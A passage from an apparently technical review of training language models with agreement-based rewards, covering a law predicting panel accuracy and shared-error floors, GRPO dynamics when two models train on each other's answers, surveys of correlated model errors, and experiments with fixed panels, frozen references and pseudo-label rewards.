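Liu tested the law on a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. These are far larger than the models in most of the training experiments. Liu measured the law's inputs on each benchmark and compared its predictions with the panel's results.

| Benchmark | Panel accuracy, observed | Predicted | Floor, observed | Predicted |
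|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 97.3% | 97.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 73.4% | 75.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 75.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 53.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 38.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 45.8% | 46.1% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The mean error was 2.8 percentage points on accuracy and 0.9 on the floor. The largest errors on accuracy were on the two AIME sets, at 5.6 and 9.8 points. Each set has only 30 problems, and Liu shows that uncertainty in the inputs could account for errors this large. But all seven predicted accuracies are too high, which is unlikely to be chance, and counting ties as correct raises the predictions. On another panel, which included Claude Opus 4.8, the law's mean error on accuracy was 3.6 points, and it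 predicted 79.1 per cent on AIME 2024 when the panel scored 90.0.

The error on the floor is small partly because most of the floors are close to zero. Leaving out MMLU-Pro, a guess of 1 per cent for every benchmark would miss by 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the law. With a single s, the law predicted a floor of 41.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, almost three times the observed figure, because wrong answers to ten-option questions cluster on several options. Liu therefore replaced sᴹ with Σ sⱼᴹ, where sⱼ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the j-th most common wrong answer, and the table uses this version. With a single s, the mean errors were 5.5 points on accuracy and 4.6 on the floor.

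All the inputs require a labelled sample, which Liu estimates needs only a few hundred problems. The law therefore can't be used to tell whether an agreement reward is safe in a field without an answer key. Liu also measured the inputs on the same answers that the panel then voted on, which made the test easier than a forecast. In a stricter check, Liu took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks and still got a mean error of 2.4 points on accuracy, but a and ρ came from the benchmark under test.

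The shared errors on GPQA support the idea of a common wrong answer. The four models were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 problems. Two of these were grading faults, where the panel had given the right answer in a different format. In the other four, the models made the same assumption. For example, all four reported an enthalpy as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave 11.44 kJ per gram. Some of these "errors" are about which form of answer was expected, and more models trained on the same textbooks would probably repeat them.

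### Two models that train each other

Liu's law describes fixed models, but an agreement reward changes the model being trained. Yang and colleagues work out the direction of this change for a single problem. Let p be the policy's chance of answering correctly. In each update, the policy produces K rollouts, of which C are correct. K is odd, so there are no ties.

The derivation uses the GRPO advantage. If the target is correct and C of the K rollouts are correct, the rewards have mean C/K and standard deviation σ = √(C(K − C))/K. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − C/K)/σ and each wrong one has −(C/K)/σ. Yang and colleagues track the policy through its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. As the log-odds increase, the log-probability of a correct answer rises at rate 1 − p and that of a wrong answer falls at rate p. Multiplying each advantage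 by the corresponding rate of change and averaging over the K rollouts gives σ. If the target is wrong, every advantage changes sign and the result is −σ. Each update therefore moves the log-odds in proportion to σ, up if the target is correct and down if it is wrong.

Under a self-consistency reward, the policy's own majority sets the target. For K = 3, only C = 2 and C = 1 produce an update, and both have σ = √2/3, or about 0.47. The expected push is

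0.47 × [3p²(1 − p) − 3p(1 − p)²] = 0.47 × 3p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Its sign depends only on 2p − 1, so self-reward pushes each model towards the answer it already favours. The probability p moves towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below. The same holds for larger K, because each result with c correct rollouts pairs with one that has K − c correct rollouts, the same σ and the opposite sign.

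Now let models A and B each take their target from the other's majority. Write V(p) for the probability that a majority of K rollouts is correct. In continuous time, the equations are

dp_A/dt = q(p_A) × [2V(p_B) − 1] and dp_B/dt = q(p_B) × [2V(p_A) − 1].

Here q is positive and depends on the learning rate and the policy's own uncertainty. It is largest when the policy's probability is one half and shrinks as that probability approaches 0 or 1. The direction in which each model moves therefore depends only on whether the other model's probability is above or below one half, and its speed depends partly on its own uncertainty.

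If both models start on the same side of one half, they continue in that direction. If they start on opposite sides, they move towards each other, and the one that crosses first joins the other's side. Yang and colleagues find a quantity that stays constant throughout this process, and it shows that the model that starts closer to one half always crosses first. Both models therefore end up correct when

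p_A + p_B > 1,

and both end up wrong when the sum is below 1.

Yang and colleagues give the example of p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.2, which sum to 1.1, so both models reach the correct answer. Solving the equations for K = 3 shows that p_B at first rises almost four times as fast as p_A falls, because A is much more certain. By the time p_B reaches 0.5, p_A has dropped only to about 0.86, and then both rise. Suppose these values hold on half the problems and the models swap roles on the other half, so each starts with an average accuracy of 0.55. Self-reward would take each model to 0.5, since it would become certain of the right answer on one half and of the wrong answer on the other. Training on each other's answers would take both to 1.0.

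The example works only because the model that is right is more certain than the model that is wrong. With starting values of 0.6 and 0.3, both models end up wrong, although the first would have reached the correct answer alone. This risk matters most when the reference is weaker than the policy. If the starting values were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, mutual training would double the share of problems that both models get right, from a quarter to a half. But it would also double the share that both get wrong, so average accuracy would be the same as under self-reward. If the two models have the same chance as each other of being right on every problem, they also gain nothing, because p_A + p_B > 1 only if both are already above one half.

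The equations also cover a frozen reference, whose learning rate is zero. In that case, the policy moves towards whatever answer the reference favours, however confident the policy was at the start.

These results rest on strong simplifications:

- **One problem in isolation.** The model ignores the other problems in a batch, which supplied nearly all of the change in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, so the real path may look quite different.
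- **A single wrong answer.** The model merges all wrong answers into one, which puts the threshold at one half. When wrong answers scatter, the correct answer can win a vote with much less than half the samples. Merging also makes wrong targets look more harmful. In the earlier worked example, the reference answering 20 caused no update, but here it would reward the three 12s.
- **Idealised training.** The theorem assumes equal learning rates and very small updates, with no clipping and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. If one model learns more slowly, it has more influence on where the pair ends up, and the boundary is no longer p_A + p_B = 1.

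The theorem gives a plausible reason why two models can correct each other, but it can't predict how much a real training run will gain.

### Whether biases average out

Yuan and colleagues offer a different argument for their pooled vote of four models. They represent each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its content. They assume that model n's answers follow a normal distribution centred on the truth plus a bias εₙ, and that the biases are independent across models and average zero. As the number of models grows, the mean bias goes to zero and the average answer approaches the truth. They conclude that a majority vote will pick the correct answer.

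The last step doesn't follow, because an average can differ from a vote. If the correct answer is 14 and the models answer 10, 10, 17 and 19, the average is 14 but the most common answer is 10. The argument also relies on a limit of infinitely many models, while the experiments used four.

Its main weakness is the assumption that the biases are independent, which is most of what it needs to show. Yuan and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the models come from different vendors, with different architectures and training data. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, yet their errors were still clearly correlated. If each bias has variance τ² and each pair has correlation c, the variance of the average bias over N models is

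τ² [1 + (N − 1)c] / N.

The variance of the average bias is τ² divided by the effective number of voters. With four models, the typical size of the average bias is half that of a single model's bias if the biases are independent, and 79 per cent of it if their correlation is c = 0.5. At that correlation, it would still be 71 per cent with infinitely many models.

The assumption that biases average to zero also matters. If all the models share a bias b because they learned the same misconception, their average approaches the truth plus b. Adding models then makes the average more precise, but it is still wrong by b.

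## Surveys of how often language models make the same mistakes

The formula for the shared-error floor uses how often models fail on the same questions and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Several studies have measured one or both of these rates by comparing the answers of existing models. Most use multiple-choice tests, because public leaderboards store each model's answer to every question.

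### Why raw agreement misleads

The obvious measure, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, rises with accuracy even if the models have nothing in common. Two independent models that are each right on 90 per cent of questions will both be right on 81 per cent, so they agree on at least that many. If each is right on 50 per cent, both will be right on only 25 per cent.

A short list of options also raises agreement. If the two models with 50 per cent accuracy choose among wrong options at random, they give the same wrong answer on 25 per cent of true-or-false questions, 8 per cent of four-option questions and 3 per cent of ten-option questions.

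Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for both effects with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The agreement expected from independent models is

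c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)m,

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with their accuracy would.

Suppose two models always answer with certainty and agree on 70 per cent of four-option questions. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, independent models would agree on 41 per cent, and κ is 0.49. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, independent models would agree on 65 per cent, and κ is only 0.13.

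An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model is right or wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts them as disagreement. This suits the study of agreement rewards, which models earn only when their answers match.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem more simply, by looking only at questions that both models get wrong. They used answers from two leaderboards based on versions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, cover 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from Stanford's Helm leaderboard cover 71 open and proprietary models and 14,042 four-option questions.

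| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| Helm | 60.0% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

An excess of this size matters for an agreement reward. In the earlier example of two models with 70 per cent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5, about one in 13 of their matching answers was wrong. If the models gave the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, as on Helm, about one in six matching answers would be wrong.

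Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found this pattern among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test with up to ten options. All 37 got the same 160 of its roughly 12,000 questions wrong. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, about 23 per cent would have picked the most popular wrong answer to a question. The actual share varied fairly evenly from 23 to 100 per cent, so nearly all the models gave the same wrong answer to some questions, while their answers to others varied widely.

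All 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of them did so on six more. For six of these seven questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such faults rare, but they mean that surveys slightly overstate how often models make the same mistakes.

Newer models still choose the same wrong options. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent on Helm. If the 87 per cent is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choice would already give 67 per cent when two models fail and 63 per cent when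 three do, and a lone failing model would count as 100 per cent.

Only five questions were missed by all 15 models. Two of these had "both" or "none" as the correct option, and one asked about a document that the prompt left out. The other two were ambiguous or depended on a contested legal doctrine.

The multiple-choice format can also produce matching errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond their differences in overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably doesn't explain the matches between larger models. But most training experiments use small models, and a developer who trains one on multiple-choice questions could shuffle the options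 separately for the policy and the reference to avoid rewarding a shared letter preference.

### Which models share mistakes

Kim and colleagues ran regressions over all pairs of models to find which features are associated with matching wrong answers. The table shows how many percentage points each feature adds to the matching rate, with the others held constant.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
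|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, two accurate models from different developers give the same wrong answer on about 74 per cent of the questions they both miss, compared with 62 per cent for two models of average accuracy from the same developer. Models of similar size also share more of their errors. These features together explain 34 per cent of the variation on Hugging Face and 61 per cent on Helm, so a model's origins are only a rough guide to which models share its mistakes. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

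The effect of accuracy depends partly on the measure. When Kim and colleagues counted every question that at least one model missed, neither model's accuracy had an effect by itself on Hugging Face. Instead, models matched more when they were about equally accurate, and this effect was as large for two weak models as for two strong ones. On Helm, higher accuracy still went with more matching errors.

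Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and on most tasks in Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. CAPA can make confident models look more alike because it uses their probabilities, but the trend also appeared when Goel and colleagues used only each model's top answer.

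Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training on following instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a different architecture makes a model less similar to others. They used Falcon3 Mamba, which has a different design from the usual transformer. Among instruction-tuned versions, its κ was 0.11 with the Falcon3 transformer from the same developer, 0.07 with Llama 3.1 and 0.06 with Mistral. The Falcon3 transformer was more similar to Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with κ of 0.17 and 0.16. The researchers conclude that architecture may matter less than training data. But the least similar pairs differed in both architecture and developer, which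 suggests that changing both reduces similarity. One Mamba model is too little evidence to settle this.

Manrique and colleagues grouped their 15 models by raw agreement and found that the groups reflected accuracy more than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grouping by raw agreement would produce much of this pattern by itself, because accurate models often both give the right answer. Given their accuracies, Opus and Gemini would agree on 79 per cent of questions even if they answered independently, while the two weakest models would agree on 40 per cent.

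Bradley compared only wrong answers and found that Anthropic's models formed a group, as did most of Meta's Llama models. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct was unlike every other model, though neither its base model nor its successor, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, stood out. Models from the same family are more likely to make the same mistakes, but they don't always do so.

### Predicting shared errors without an answer key

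All these comparisons need questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors from ordinary text instead. They infer how alike two models are from their writing, without using records of who made the models or what data they learned from.

1. Each of 38 models writes 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts.
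2. For each pair of models, a compression program compresses one response from each, first separately and then joined together. If joining them adds little to the compressed size, the responses share many patterns and the models are close.
3. The program repeats this with the bytes of each response scrambled. A regression removes the part of the distance that the scrambled text predicts, which leaves differences in how the models order their text.

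Tieman and Markou then compared these distances with the models' errors on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. They estimated how often this would happen by chance partly from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on each question. CAPA, by contrast, assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so one tempting option can make unrelated models look similar. For an agreement reward, though, a match on a tempting wrong option does harm whatever its cause.

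More distant pairs shared fewer errors. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors averaged −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in rank. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Shared error fell from 0.167 above chance among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant, which was still above chance.

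The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, models that were farther apart shared slightly more errors. A developer could use the measure to shortlist reference models when no answer key exists, but it is a weak guide. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves a vote.

### Using models' answers as the key

Manrique and colleagues also tested a majority vote of their 15 models, which scored 84.3 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5. They conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from access to legal sources, because the models get the same questions wrong.

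The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6 per cent, and their majority vote was more accurate than 11 of them. Shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy, since 15 models with the same average accuracy but independent errors would reach about 98 per cent. For a typical model in the panel, the vote would still be a better training target than its own answers, but for the four strongest models it would be a worse one. Without an answer key, a developer may not know which models those are.

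Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, and argue that the group "knows" the answers but voting can't recover them. This figure is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues graded models against a single model's answers, as an agreement reward does. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models because mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct, and the overstatement was often largest for models from the grading model's own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks when they were right and the grading model was wrong.

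Language models also favour similar models when they judge free text. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether written answers to MMLU-Pro questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 per cent against 41. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy. A developer who uses a language model to decide whether two explanations agree could therefore introduce the same bias.

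### Numerical estimates and forecasts

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures shared errors outside multiple-choice questions, on Fermi estimation, which asks for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two estimates from the same small model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for estimates from different models. By the formula for effective votes, 30 estimates from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 from different models to about 1.65, so using different models helped only a little. Errors were not clearly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

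*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Neither task closely resembles the mathematics problems in most training experiments, on which Liu's panel rarely gave the same wrong answer. The high matching rates on multiple-choice tests therefore probably overstate the risk of rewarding agreement in mathematics, but they are a reason for caution in fields where answers come from a short list.

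### Whether training amplifies shared mistakes

None of these surveys trained a model on an agreement reward, so they can't show whether such training makes shared mistakes more common. The policy might learn the reference's mistakes, making the two models' errors more alike as training continues. Or the wrong rewards might mostly cancel out, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, although that is less likely when shared mistakes follow a pattern. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often the policy and the reference give the same wrong answer before and after training, using questions with a reliable answer key.

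## Experiments with a fixed panel of models

Before training a policy on agreement, a developer can check whether agreement picks out correct answers. The simplest check keeps every model fixed. One model writes several solutions to a problem, a panel of other models solves the same problem, and the developer uses the panel's answers to choose which solution to return. Since no model learns during the test, the models' mistakes can't become more alike.

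### Choosing among twelve solutions

Liu ran this check on seven benchmarks, as follows.

1. Qwen3-235B writes 12 candidate solutions to each problem, sampled at random.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the problem once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work.
3. Each candidate gets a point for every panel member that reached the same final answer, and the candidate with the most points wins. Ties go to the answer that is most common among the 12.

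Two other methods choose from the same 12 candidates. Self-consistency takes the most common answer. In self-scoring, Qwen3-235B rates each candidate from 0 to 10 and keeps the highest-rated one. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of the 12 candidates is right, so it is the upper limit for every method. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Problems | Self-scoring | Self-consistency | Panel agreement | Limit |
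|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 62.2 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA | 198 | 26.3 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

The panel beat self-consistency on all seven, by very different margins. On AIME 2024 it found 17 right answers and self-consistency found 11. The other 13 problems had no correct candidate, so 17 was the most that any method could find. Thirty problems is a small test, but the panel solved every problem that self-consistency solved, plus six more. If the two methods were equally good, all six differences would favor the panel only once in 64 tries. On GPQA the panel gained only five questions out of 198, which isn't statistically significant.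 Self-scoring was never clearly better than self-consistency and was usually worse, so a model seems to be bad at judging its own solutions.

The panel could have done better because its members make different mistakes from Qwen3-235B, or because they are better at the problems. On AIME 2024 at least one member, DeepSeek-V3.2, was better. When Liu had it write the candidates instead of Qwen, self-consistency scored 63.3 per cent, more than the panel had scored with Qwen's candidates. With DeepSeek's candidates, the panel scored 83.3 per cent.

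To separate the two explanations, Liu compared votes among different models with votes among repeated samples of one model, averaging over the same four models so that the typical voter was equally accurate in both cases. Votes among different models were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The direct evidence that differences among models help, apart from the models' strength, therefore comes mostly from the 30 problems in AIME 2024, although Liu also found that errors were less correlated between models than between samples of one model. Liu acknowledges that when the members are very unequal, the panel's vote doesn't beat its strongest member. The vote is still useful because a developer without an answer key usually can't tell which member is strongest.

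Liu also compared the panel with four *reward models*, which are networks that developers train on labelled solutions to score new ones. On MATH-500, the panel scored 96.6 per cent and the reward models scored between 92.8 and 95.6 per cent, but the difference between the panel and the best reward model, AceMath-72B-RM, was not significant. On GPQA, the reward models scored between 26.8 and 32.3 per cent, and none did better than self-consistency. They were trained on mathematics, so these results are weak evidence of how a reward model trained on science would do.

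### How far to trust a unanimous panel

For training, a developer needs to know which of the panel's answers to trust, as well as which is most popular. The table shows the results when Liu had the four models, now including Qwen3-235B as a voter, answer each problem directly.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all problems | Share with a unanimous panel | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
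| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On MATH-500, two of the panel's 425 unanimous answers were wrong. On the 75 problems where the panel split, its most common answer was right about 73 per cent of the time. All 16 unanimous answers on the AIME sets were right, but 16 is too few to rule out an error rate as high as 17 per cent. The panel did much worse on GPQA, where it was unanimous on just 26 questions and wrong on six of them. When it split on GPQA, its most common answer was right only 31 per cent of the time.

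A developer who trained only on unanimous answers would get fairly accurate labels in mathematics. But the panel tends to be unanimous on problems that are easy for its members, and a capable policy probably learns the least from these. On GPQA, the developer would throw away 87 per cent of the questions and still train on many wrong labels.

Unanimity can also reduce the number of model calls needed for labelling. Liu asked two models first, and the other two only when the first pair disagreed. This matched the accuracy of asking all four on each of the five benchmarks where Liu tried it, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA. The accuracies were almost certain to match, because once two models agree, the other two can at best tie with them.

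### When the whole panel is wrong

Of the six unanimous errors on GPQA, two were the grading faults already described, and counting those as correct raises the unanimous panel's accuracy from 77 to 85 per cent. Besides the enthalpy question, the genuine errors were:

- An absorption line at a distance of 2.1 gigaparsecs. All four models linked it to the 21 cm line of hydrogen, but the key names the cold atomic interstellar medium. Cold atomic hydrogen does absorb at 21 cm, so the models may have been close to the expected answer.
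- The number of revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. All four answered 2,500 and the key has 3,536. The key's figure is √2 times the models' figure, so the disagreement is probably about an assumption, such as the average accelerating voltage, rather than a slip in arithmetic.
- The product of a chemical reaction that adds fluorine. All four identified the compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional arrangement.

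Liu describes GPQA as a multiple-choice test graded by letter, but the answers quoted here are written out, so the grader must have compared free text on at least some questions. Strict grading would then explain more of the low GPQA scores than the two acknowledged faults suggest.

### Agreement between programs

Liu also tested agreement on code, using the 164 programming problems of HumanEval+. Each of the four models wrote a program for each problem, and Liu ran the four programs on the same inputs, about 25 per problem. Two programs agreed if they gave identical outputs on every input. Liu then used separate tests to check whether the programs were correct.

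All four programs behaved identically on 147 problems and passed the tests on 95.2 per cent of them. On the other 17 problems, the programs split into groups, and a program from the largest group passed on only 9 (52.9 per cent). Overall, the panel's choice passed on 90.9 per cent of problems, slightly below the best single model's 93.3 per cent.

The panel was unanimous but wrong on seven problems, about 4 per cent of the set, which is similar to its rate on OlympiadBench. The inputs came from the benchmark, whose makers chose them to expose faults. A developer with a new programming task would have to generate such inputs.

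### Fine-tuning on answers that match the panel

Liu then used agreement as a training target. The method, *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, filters the policy's own solutions and trains on the ones that pass.

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems.
2. Three frozen references (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B) answer the same problems, and their most common answer becomes the target. The policy has no vote.
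3. Liu keeps up to two matching solutions per problem and trains the policy to reproduce them.

For comparison, Liu repeated the process with two other targets, the policy's own majority answer and the correct answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction training.

| Policy | Target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
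|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Policy's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Three references | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Correct answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B | Policy's own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B | Three references | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B | Correct answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

With the small policy, the references gave most of the benefit that correct answers gave on MATH-500, and three times the benefit of the policy's own majority. At 7B, the advantage over the policy's own majority disappeared. Liu writes that the references matched or beat that majority on every benchmark at that size, but the majority was slightly ahead in the figures for MATH-500 and GPQA.

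Liu trained each version once, so chance could explain much of this. The 3-point gap on MATH-500 at 1.5B is 15 problems out of 500. On GSM8K, the 7B policy gained less from correct answers than from either kind of pseudo-label, which is hard to explain except as noise.

Liu suggests that the larger policy gained nothing extra because its own samples were already reliable. But before training, the larger policy scored 50.5 per cent on MATH-500 and the smaller one 55. The two policies differ in instruction training as well as size, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. A policy also needs room to improve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76 per cent on MATH-500, and no target helped it, including the correct answers.

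Filtering leaves out much of what makes reinforcement learning risky. The policy writes its solutions once, before training, so its answers can't drift towards the reward and then set the next round's target. Collapse therefore can't build up, which probably makes the policy's own majority look like a better target than it would be in reinforcement learning. Filtering also reinforces the solutions that match without lowering the probability of the others.

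### Reinforcement learning with a frozen reference

One baseline in *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for agreeing with a single frozen model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, and a much smaller policy received a reward for matching those answers. In a separate baseline, the same 72B model read each solution and judged whether it was correct. All versions used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem.

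The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the paper's five mathematics tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and the AMC competition set).

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Matching the policy's own majority | 34.9 | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| The same reward, in another experiment | 26.7 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
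| Approval by the 72B model | 37.3 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Matching the 72B model's answer | 39.1 | 33.2 | 45.6 |
| Matching the correct answer | 38.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |

All three policies scored 1.8 to 4.2 points higher when rewarded for matching the frozen reference than when rewarded for matching their own majority answer. For the two smaller policies, the frozen reference worked as well as the answer key. Asking the 72B model to solve the problem also worked better than asking it to judge solutions, which is consistent with Liu's test, where self-scoring was weak.

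The third row shows how unstable such results can be. It comes from a variant of Chen and colleagues' method that rewards the majority answer if a proof checker confirms it and, as a fallback, also if the checker doesn't. By their formula, this is the same as ordinary majority voting, yet the two runs differ by almost 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap probably reflects chance differences in when a run collapses, or some difference in set-up, though Chen and colleagues interpret it as evidence about the fallback reward. Gaps of two points are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, but the frozen reference did beat both majority runs for every policy.

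The reference was also far larger than the policies. It is from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B and has the same developer as Qwen3-1.7B. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that a small policy can learn from a strong model's answers, but it can't show what a reference of similar strength would add.

### Why a reward copies fewer errors than imitation

A developer who has a reference's answers can train the policy to reproduce them, which is *supervised fine-tuning*, instead of rewarding agreement with them. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in speech recognition in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*. Their policy combines a speech encoder with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and had been trained on audiobooks. They adapted it to banking phone calls using transcripts from frozen outside models, with no human transcripts.

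The measure is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. A rollout's reward is 1 minus its word error rate against the outside model's transcript, so the reward for agreement is graded. Before training, the policy's error rate on the test calls was 66.4 per cent. The table gives the error rates after training, in per cent.

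| Source of transcripts | Error in the transcripts | Policy trained to reproduce them | Policy rewarded for matching them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 ASR | 11.1 | 13.8 | 11.4 |
| Humans | 0 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

When trained on transcripts from Whisper Tiny, a small and error-prone model, the rewarded policy ended with about half the error rate of the transcripts. This comparison is rough because the transcripts cover the training calls, while the policies were scored on test calls. The reward had no advantage with human transcripts, so it helps by making the policy more tolerant of wrong labels.

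GRPO can tolerate errors in the outside model's transcripts because it only compares rollouts with each other. Suppose the outside model gets one word wrong in a ten-word sentence, and four rollouts contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 mistakes, none of them at that word. Scored against the true transcript, the rollouts would earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Scored against the faulty one, they earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Subtracting the mean removes the difference, so the normalized advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases. But if the second rollout's only mistake is the same one the outside model made, it earns 1.0 while the correct rollout earns 0.9.

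A wrong label therefore does harm only to the extent that the policy already makes the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that before training, a given wrong word from the outside transcript appeared in 10 to 30 per cent of rollouts. After supervised fine-tuning it appeared in more than 95 per cent, and the rewards became so similar that later reinforcement learning could correct little.

The abstract reports that the rewarded policy copied only 27 per cent of the outside model's errors, but that figure is for the worst transcripts, those with 11 or more errors. When a transcript had a single error, the policy copied it 68 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent under supervised fine-tuning.

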